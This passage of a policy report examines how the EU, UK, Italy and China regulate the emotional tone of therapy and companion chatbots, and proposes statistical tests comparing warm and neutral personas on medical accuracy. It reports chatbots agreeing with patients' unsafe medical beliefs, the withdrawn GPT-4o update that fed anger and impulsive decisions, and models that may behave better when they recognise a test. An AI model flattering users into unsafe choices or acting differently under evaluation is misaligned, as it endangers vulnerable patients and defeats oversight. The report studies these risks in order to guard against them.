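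The disclosure duty does even less to regulate tone. A company must design its chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* argues that any interactive tool that simulates empathy needs such a notice, because a machine can imitate care convincingly but cannot care. That is a good reason to tell users they are talking to AI, but the notice is unlikely to protect them from flattery.

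The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply and lists harmful manipulation among those risks. However, the code focuses on strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a developer could complete the assessment without checking whether its model encourages individual patients to distrust their psychiatrists.

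### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to take the best-known European action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka had promoted Replika as a virtual friend that could improve users' emotional wellbeing. The Garante was worried about risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

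In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

Replika's emotional manner helps explain why the authority acted, but the fine didn't depend on it. An emotionally neutral chatbot with the same privacy notice and no age checks would have broken the same rules. Like BetterHelp in the United States, a company in Luka's position could satisfy its regulator by correcting its data practices, without changing what its chatbot says to lonely adults.

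### The UK treats compassion as a function

The MHRA updated its guidance on digital mental health products in July 2026. Under the guidance, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the user's data.

The guidance interprets medical purpose broadly. An app for "low mood" or worrying qualifies if its maker implies that people with diagnosable symptoms might use it. Evidence can include social media posts, or a depression questionnaire that lets people continue whatever their score. Regular recommendations by doctors count too. In one of the MHRA's examples, doctors recommend an app to patients with moderate depression, although the company describes it as a wellbeing product. The company must either comply with device law or make sure that people stop using the app medically. The MHRA also suggests checking what typical users think the product is for. A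 chatbot's persona could matter here, because users may well conclude that a character called "Therapist" offers therapy.

The MHRA discusses manner when it explains a product's level of functionality. A fixed sign-in form that asks for a name, email address and date of birth has "low functionality". A generative chatbot that collects sign-in details while trying to create "a welcoming and compassionate environment" has "high functionality", because it processes them with AI. An "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies "in a compassionate manner" also has high functionality. The MHRA therefore treats compassion as something the software does and doesn't list it as a possible source of harm. Its form for describing a product has a general question about potential harms, where a company could mention sycophancy or dependence, but no prompt for either.

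Great Britain's device rules come from an older EU directive and are more lenient than Rule 11. A chatbot that delivers therapy without diagnosing anyone seems to belong in class I, so its maker can certify the product itself and register it. Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulation. Since many app stores treat the UK as a single market, the MHRA warns companies that sell through them to comply with both sets of rules. The stricter EU class may therefore apply in practice to many British therapy apps.

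An independent commission set up by the MHRA has recommended changes to the British system. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that self-declaration in class I leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks, and that some of these products may need more scrutiny before use. It also wants a clearer definition of a medical device. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, as the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports.

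None of the main recommendations summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) covers conversational manner. They include continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and staged authorisation, in which a new model, like a learner driver, first works under close supervision and tight restrictions. Staged authorisation would suit the study of users' attachment to chatbots, but only if someone measures attachment during the supervised stage. The public research behind the report found that accuracy was people's top priority, which a regulator could cite to justify testing whether a chatbot's tone affects its error rate.

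The British public seems to see chatbots' emotional conduct as a risk. Medical Device Network reports that participants in earlier MHRA research were alarmed by chatbots that tried to form emotional relationships with users. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) responded to the commission's report by stressing human connection. In BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), chief experience officer Ben Kay argues that technology should complement human care, not replace it. He is concerned about chatbots replacing therapists, whatever tone they use.

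The MHRA may look more closely at manner in its AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox* in which companies and officials work together to test products and evaluation methods. MHRA's *AI Airlock* says the second phase covered seven technologies for uses such as clinical notes, cancer diagnosis and obesity treatment. On 23 November 2026 the agency opened a separate Airlock for AI in mental health with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments. Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026) reports that it will examine patient safety, evidence requirements and ways of evaluating new technologies. The programme has only just begun taking applications and has no results yet.

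A related British standard on clinical studies of mental health software is due in early 2027. The MHRA says it will cover control groups, follow-up periods, and measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement. If the standard lets companies present longer use as a success, a chatbot that makes people dependent could look effective.

### China's rules on human-like AI

According to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, China's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection, and offered little guidance on companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like services in December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues, describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat human-like inducement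 as the core risk, meaning the danger that a machine's apparent personality will lead people into dependence or poor decisions.

According to a Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), China's final measures apply to services that offer the public continuing, human-like emotional interaction. The draft didn't require the interaction to be continuing. Both versions would cover a coaching chatbot that asks every evening how a user is coping, but the final one probably excludes a symptom checker with a friendly greeting. As with the American companion laws, dropping the word "therapist" doesn't change whether a service is covered.

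The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) set specific duties to address the regulator's concern about dependence. Companies could not aim to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them dependent. They had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. They had to remind users that they were talking to AI when they first used the service, when they logged in again and when they seemed over-reliant. The service also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let users leave when they asked.

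The draft also prohibited emotional manipulation and barred companies from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Flattery would break these rules if it produced dependence or led someone into such a decision. The rule on unreasonable decisions comes close to covering a chatbot that warmly tells a patient to stop taking her tablets. Unlike the EU's ban, which also concerns distorted decisions, the draft did not require proof of significant harm.

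If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. American companion laws generally require a referral to a crisis line, which is a much lighter duty. Human intervention could save someone who ignores a phone number on a screen. But a company would need trained staff at all hours, and some users might hide suicidal thoughts if they knew the service could contact their family. The duty to assess users' emotions also intrudes on their privacy. Illinois, by contrast, forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions.

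The draft also required companies to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial regulator when they launched a human-like service or changed it substantially with new technology. They also had to carry out an assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final measures still contain safety assessments and duties to prevent addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The draft's figures and wording are a less reliable guide to current law, since the definition of a covered service changed before adoption.

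Ethics rules issued in spring 2026 also require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, according to Latham & Watkins. Certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health need expert review as well. These could include some therapy chatbots, though probably not every companion app.

The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures are imprecise because they define key concepts poorly, do not make clear which companies they cover, and identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. That would help with health chatbots, because a 35-year-old with psychosis may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old. They also propose separate duties for companies that serve the public directly and companies that supply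 the underlying technology. This distinction would matter when an app maker adds a warm persona to another firm's model.

China's measures also serve political aims. Their first article names national security alongside the public interest and citizens' rights. A Chinese safety assessment may therefore judge a chatbot partly on whether its content is politically acceptable, which is unrelated to how it affects a lonely or depressed user. Another country could copy the duties on dependence without adopting the political controls.

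### Who must assess emotional conduct before release?

China comes closest to requiring this, because its safety assessments apply to services defined by emotional interaction, whether or not they are sold as medical products. But an assessment can cover a company's crisis procedures and reminders without measuring how often the chatbot flatters users or how attached they become. 董 and 汪 still call for an upfront risk test, which suggests they find the existing assessment inadequate.

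In the EU, the maker of a therapy chatbot in class IIa or above must analyse its risks and satisfy an outside assessor. That analysis should cover dependence and sycophancy if they could foreseeably harm patients, though neither is mentioned in the rules. The maker of a wellness chatbot usually has no such duty. In Great Britain, even the maker of a therapy chatbot may be able to assess its own product, and the MHRA's guidance contains no instruction to consider manner. From July 2027, California will require companies to assess the risks that companion chatbots pose to children, so it will go further than the EU or the UK on this point.

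None of the three explicitly requires a company to test whether a warmer tone makes its chatbot less accurate. A European assessor could ask for such a test under existing law, and the MHRA could try one in its new Airlock.

No country appears to have a more direct national rule on chatbots' emotional conduct than China. Australia's online safety codes have covered AI companions since March 2026, but they are mainly meant to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children, so a chatbot that avoids such material can still tell a child that nobody else understands her.

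## How could tone be tested before release?

No law in the United States, the EU, the UK or China appears to require companies to compare how often their chatbots are wrong in different tones. Researchers and professional bodies have proposed parts of such a test, mostly as good practice, and existing benchmarks cover other parts.

### Who has proposed testing?

The best template for a test is the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They want developers to study persona training more rigorously and governance frameworks to cover *downstream customisation*, but they don't propose a legal duty. Downstream customisation means changes that other companies make after a developer has tested and released a model, such as when a start-up gives another company's model a warmer tone.

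The American Psychological Association goes further in its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025), telling developers that every model intended for wellness or mental health support must undergo an independent audit of safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release. This professional advice has no legal force, and the association asks lawmakers to require independent testing before release only for systems that children and teenagers can use. It also wants developers to limit sycophancy but doesn't list it among the subjects of the audit, so an auditor could follow the advice without measuring sycophancy. The association has since launched a "digital badge" programme that rates products' scientific backing and privacy protections, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

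At the FDA's November 2025 hearing, the MIT speakers Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel proposed giving outside testers technical access to mental health products. Hilel said that anyone can run automated tests on a general-purpose model through its programming interface, but that mental health products offer no such interface and their terms of service forbid automated testing in bulk. According to the FDA transcript, the two speakers also want clinicians and patients to help write safety benchmarks, which the agency could later use as a basis for regulation.

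Patricia Arean, who sat on the psychological association's advisory panel, wanted chatbots to earn credentials as therapists do. Reviewers would read transcripts and consider who built the chatbot and which therapy it claims to follow, and a state might then license it. But reviewers can't tell from a few dozen transcripts that a new tone has raised the error rate from 10% to 13%.

New York's new law on companion chatbots bans sycophancy in conversations with minors, and 42 attorneys general sent companies a letter asking them to test for it. Neither prescribes a test of accuracy, and no bill or technical standard appears to require companies to measure error rates for each tone.

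### A test step by step

Suppose the company behind Robin, the invented wellness chatbot with "a kind voice for stressful days", wants to know whether that voice makes its medical answers worse. It could proceed as follows:

1. Doctors collect medical questions with undisputed answers, including questions that Robin's users are likely to ask, such as whether they can stop an antidepressant suddenly.
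2. The testers write each question in three versions. One is neutral, one comes from a sad user, and one comes from a user who is sure of a wrong answer.
3. The company sets up a neutral version of Robin with the same underlying model, medical information and safety instructions.
4. The testers put every question to both Robins several times, using the settings that customers will get.
5. A judge, either a person or a language model, marks each reply against the answer key, and doctors check a sample of the marks.
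6. The testers compare the two Robins question by question. Robin passes only if its extra errors stay within a limit that the company or regulator set before the test.

The answer key also needs checking. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) sampled 250 medical exam questions but dropped 31 because the researchers could not recover a valid reference answer.

Test results also depend on which emotion the user expresses and where it appears in the message. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to questions, one version of Llama lost 5.3 points of accuracy on medical reasoning if the remark came after the question and 2.0 points if it came before. Desperation reduced medical reasoning accuracy the most in two of the three Llama versions. A company that tested only a mild "I'm a bit sad" at the start of a message could therefore miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote five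 statements for each type of context and attached the same statement to the same question for every model, so that differences in wording could not favour one model.

The testers also have to confirm that the two Robins sound different to people. Ibrahim and colleagues used both human raters and an automatic warmth score, but that score may measure empathy poorly. When Shi and colleagues tested which of two replies was more empathetic, the score matched human raters' choices only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

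Marking should be strict. Under the warmth experiment's lenient marking, a chatbot would pass if it mentioned withdrawal symptoms and then praised the user for stopping. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) used a better rule for medicine, counting a reply as unsafe if it supported the patient's unsafe belief, even if it also contained sensible warnings. The company should report refusals separately, or Robin could pass by declining the hard questions.

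### How many questions would it take?

The numbers in this example don't come from any rule or product. Suppose the neutral Robin answers 10% of questions wrongly, and the regulator will accept an error rate at most 3 percentage points higher from the warm version. The regulator wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing the warm version if the true gap is 3 points. The company wants a 90% chance of passing if there is no gap.

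If each Robin answered a separate set of questions, the simple formula for the size of each set would be:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,100

The values 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to the 2.5% and 90% requirements. The middle terms measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the limit. Halving the limit to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of questions to about 8,400. The formula assumes that warmth does no harm. If the warm Robin were one point worse, a difference the regulator would accept, the company would need about 4,900 questions per set to keep its 90% chance of passing.

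Pairing, in which both Robins answer the same questions, reduces these numbers because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Both usually get very hard questions wrong, for example, so those don't count. If the Robins differed in this way on 6% of questions, with each being the correct one half the time, about 700 questions would be enough.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single run mixes the effect of tone with luck. Repeated runs average out only the luck, so they can't fully replace additional questions. Suppose that a third of the variation between the two Robins comes from particular questions that one of them reliably gets wrong, and the rest from luck. Five runs would then reduce the number of questions from 700 to about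 330, but raise the number of replies from 1,400 to 3,300. Even with unlimited runs, the company would need about 230 questions. Repeating questions is usually worthwhile, because a doctor has to check every question, while a computer can produce extra replies cheaply.

Robin should have to pass separately with neutral, sad and mistaken users, because an average could hide a failure with one group. This makes the test harder to pass by luck, but it also makes a harmless product more likely to fail. If a harmless Robin had a 90% chance of passing each part and the results were independent, it would pass all three only about 73% of the time. The company could compensate by asking more questions.

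A regulator should also be wary of a finding of "no significant difference", because a company could get one by running a small test. Ibrahim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares paired right and wrong answers to test whether two models differ. That suited their purpose, but with 50 questions per set and a 10% error rate, the measured difference could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. The company should have to show that the whole plausible range of extra errors lies below the limit.

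The 3-point limit is a judgement about acceptable harm that can't be derived from statistics. Three extra mistakes in a hundred may be tolerable for questions about vitamins but not for questions about stopping lithium. The regulator would also need to cap the warm version's overall error rate. Otherwise, a warm Robin that was wrong 31% of the time could pass because the neutral version was wrong 30% of the time.

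### What existing benchmarks measure

None of the main mental health benchmarks tests whether the same chatbot makes more medical errors in one tone than in another. But they do show how to test long conversations and how far an automated judge can replace a clinician.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models with 200 simulated patients, some of whom gradually revealed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validates VERA-MH, an open-source test limited to suicide risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) covers a wider range of concerning behaviour towards vulnerable users. *MedPRESS*, the most relevant to wrong medical advice, has 600 cases in which a patient starts with an unsafe belief and then pushes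 harder, citing personal experience, friends and online articles before demanding agreement.

| Source | What the test measures | Form of conversation | Automated judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | Recognising and exploring several kinds of risk | Up to 20 turns with a simulated patient | Matched clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Detecting and responding to suicide risk | Simulated conversations of 20 turns | In line with licensed clinicians, and usually stricter when they differed |
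| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | Concerning replies to vulnerable users | Simulated conversations, each run three times | Correlation of 0.49, against 0.41 between two clinicians |
| Joy and Farhan | Giving in to unsafe medical beliefs | Five scripted patient messages | 92.5% average agreement among the judge and two annotators |

In results Vowels and colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, with 96.11. The lowest risk score was 52.39. Nearly every model did well on supportive conversation, but scores for asking about the danger, for example whether a suicidal patient had a plan, ranged from 22 to 93. A regulator who checked only whether a chatbot sounded supportive would miss most of that difference.

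Vowels and colleagues also ran models with and without instructions to behave therapeutically, which resembles comparing personas. The instructions mainly helped the weaker models. This is encouraging for companies that write careful prompts, but the researchers scored how the models handled risk and the quality of the conversation, and did not count factual errors about medicines.

*MedPRESS* found much worse results. Across 20 models and four types of prompt, only 5.9% of first replies agreed with the patient's unsafe belief. The figure rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience, and to 75.7% by the fifth message. Over the whole conversation, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed least often, in 21.9% of its replies. Most of the others were open models, several of them small, so the average is weak evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026. An instruction to resist sycophancy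 reduced unsafe agreement from about 58% to 44%. Giving the model a named persona, "Andrew", barely changed the rate.

### Can an automated judge replace a clinician?

In *K-Bench*, the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another 89.4% of the time. This comparison favors the judge because a consensus of several clinicians is more stable than one clinician's opinion, and so easier to match. The 94.2% also comes from the transcripts the researchers used to calibrate the judge, so agreement on new conversations may be lower. The judge did worst on the severity of suicide risk, where it matched the consensus 77.5% of the time and clinicians matched one another 65.7% of the time.

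*aipsy-judge* (2026) tested three leading models as judges of mental health conversations and found none reliable for grading safety. It compared their grades with those of only one psychologist, however, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's views. Clear criteria probably help. *K-Bench* divides its assessment into 47 narrow items. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped define safe replies to users with psychosis before the researchers tried to automate the scoring.

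Scoring Robin's medical answers should be easier than scoring its therapeutic skill, because the judge has an answer key. The judge still needs checking, especially on warm replies. Joy and Farhan compared their judge, Qwen3-32B, with people on 100 conversations, all from one model. When they tested Qwen3-32B as a chatbot, it agreed with patients' unsafe beliefs in 57.8% of its replies.

### Why one message is not enough

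A chatbot that corrects a patient once may give in later. *SPINE* (2026) reports that every model tested abandoned correct positions more often as the number of turns increased. The study counted only cases where the model had first stated the correct position, which separates sycophancy from ignorance.

Longer conversations don't always make models more sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), two of five models were less sycophantic in their reasoning over several turns than in one. For Grok 4.2, the rate fell from 37% to 11%. A regulator therefore can't take a single-message result and add a standard allowance for longer chats, so the company has to test both single messages and longer chats.

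With a script, the warm and neutral Robins receive exactly the same messages, so testers can compare their replies in pairs, but the patient can't respond to what Robin says. A simulated patient can respond, and may disclose more personal information to the warm Robin than to the neutral one. That is realistic, but the two conversations soon diverge, so testers need more of them to separate the effect of tone from chance. A sensible test would use scripts to measure the difference between tones, and simulated patients to look for failures the testers didn't anticipate.

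### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 shows that a tone change can pass a fairly thorough review. The company described four kinds of check. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some testing of questions about suicide and health. A small share of users also tried the model, and OpenAI measured their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

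None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but had not included that work in the release process. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but its scores were good, and the company released the update because users liked it.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. Two days after the rollout finished, it could tell that the model was misbehaving.

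A paired test with mistaken users might have caught the problem, since it measures whether a chatbot agrees with a user's doubts. It would not have caught everything, because the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and a message about a quarrel has no correct answer to check the reply against. To catch those effects, the company would have needed a comparison with human advice, like the one Cheng and colleagues made, or reviewers with the authority to stop the release.

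OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about personality block a launch, even when user ratings look good. This treats tone as a safety matter, but the commitment is voluntary, and the company decides which concerns are serious enough to stop a release.

AI laboratories have published some results on tone, such as Anthropic's on sycophancy and "wet blanket" replies. Measuring both is useful because a company can reduce sycophancy by making a model unpleasant. But no large laboratory is known to have published a comparison of how often a model makes medical errors when it uses different tones.

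### Could companies game the test?

Developers can train a model on test questions that are public, so Vowels and colleagues keep their prompts, scoring examples and transcripts secret. But this prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair, and two of the researchers list an affiliation with Kivira Health, not a university. A regulator could reduce both problems by holding the questions itself and replacing some of them each year.

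A company could also make the warm Robin look better by writing a careless prompt for the neutral one, so the regulator should specify the neutral prompt or at least inspect it. Or it could keep testing new versions until one passed. If it tried 20 versions of Robin, all exactly 3 points worse than the neutral one, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. The company should have to register each test beforehand and report the failures.

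A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports no case of this in its audit, and raters called only 1% of the 488 simulated exchanges clearly artificial. Newer models may be better at recognising tests.

### Cost and constant updates

A small company can run the automated part of the test. Putting 700 questions to two personas, with three kinds of user, produces 4,200 replies per run. Joy and Farhan, a team of two, scored 240,000. Expert time costs more, but one physician reviewed the safe answers for all 600 of their cases, and a company can reuse good questions. With a shared question bank, each start-up would not have to pay for its own.

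A more serious objection is that chatbots keep changing after release. Hilel told the FDA hearing that mental health chatbots can change weekly or even daily, so the version that was approved may soon be replaced. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A company can rerun an automated test after each update, including updates by its model supplier, but it can't repeat a month-long study of attachment every week.

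A rule could require more testing for larger changes. The company would run the full test for a new role, a new voice or a retrained model. A small edit to the prompt would require only a shorter test, after which the company would read a sample of real conversations. The psychological association recommends continuing human audits of a representative sample, which could catch small edits that are harmful in combination. The FDA's competency-based approach and Utah's legal defence for therapy chatbots already involve repeated testing, so either could include such a rule.

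### Whose idea of warmth?

A phrase that comforts a user in Texas may embarrass one in Finland. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. The APA points out that models learn mostly from English-language and Western material, and Shi and colleagues trained their empathy judges mainly on English text.

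Their human raters disagreed about how empathetic a reply was on a five-point scale, but they generally agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. A partial solution is therefore for testers to ask local raters to compare the two Robins instead of requiring a fixed warmth score. Native speakers should also write the messages from sad and mistaken users, because a translated "I'm feeling down" may not sound like anything a patient would say.

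Cultural differences affect how medical facts are scored much less than how tone is scored. The Finnish version of Robin may need fewer endearments than the Texan version, but both should tell a patient that stopping an antidepressant suddenly can be dangerous.
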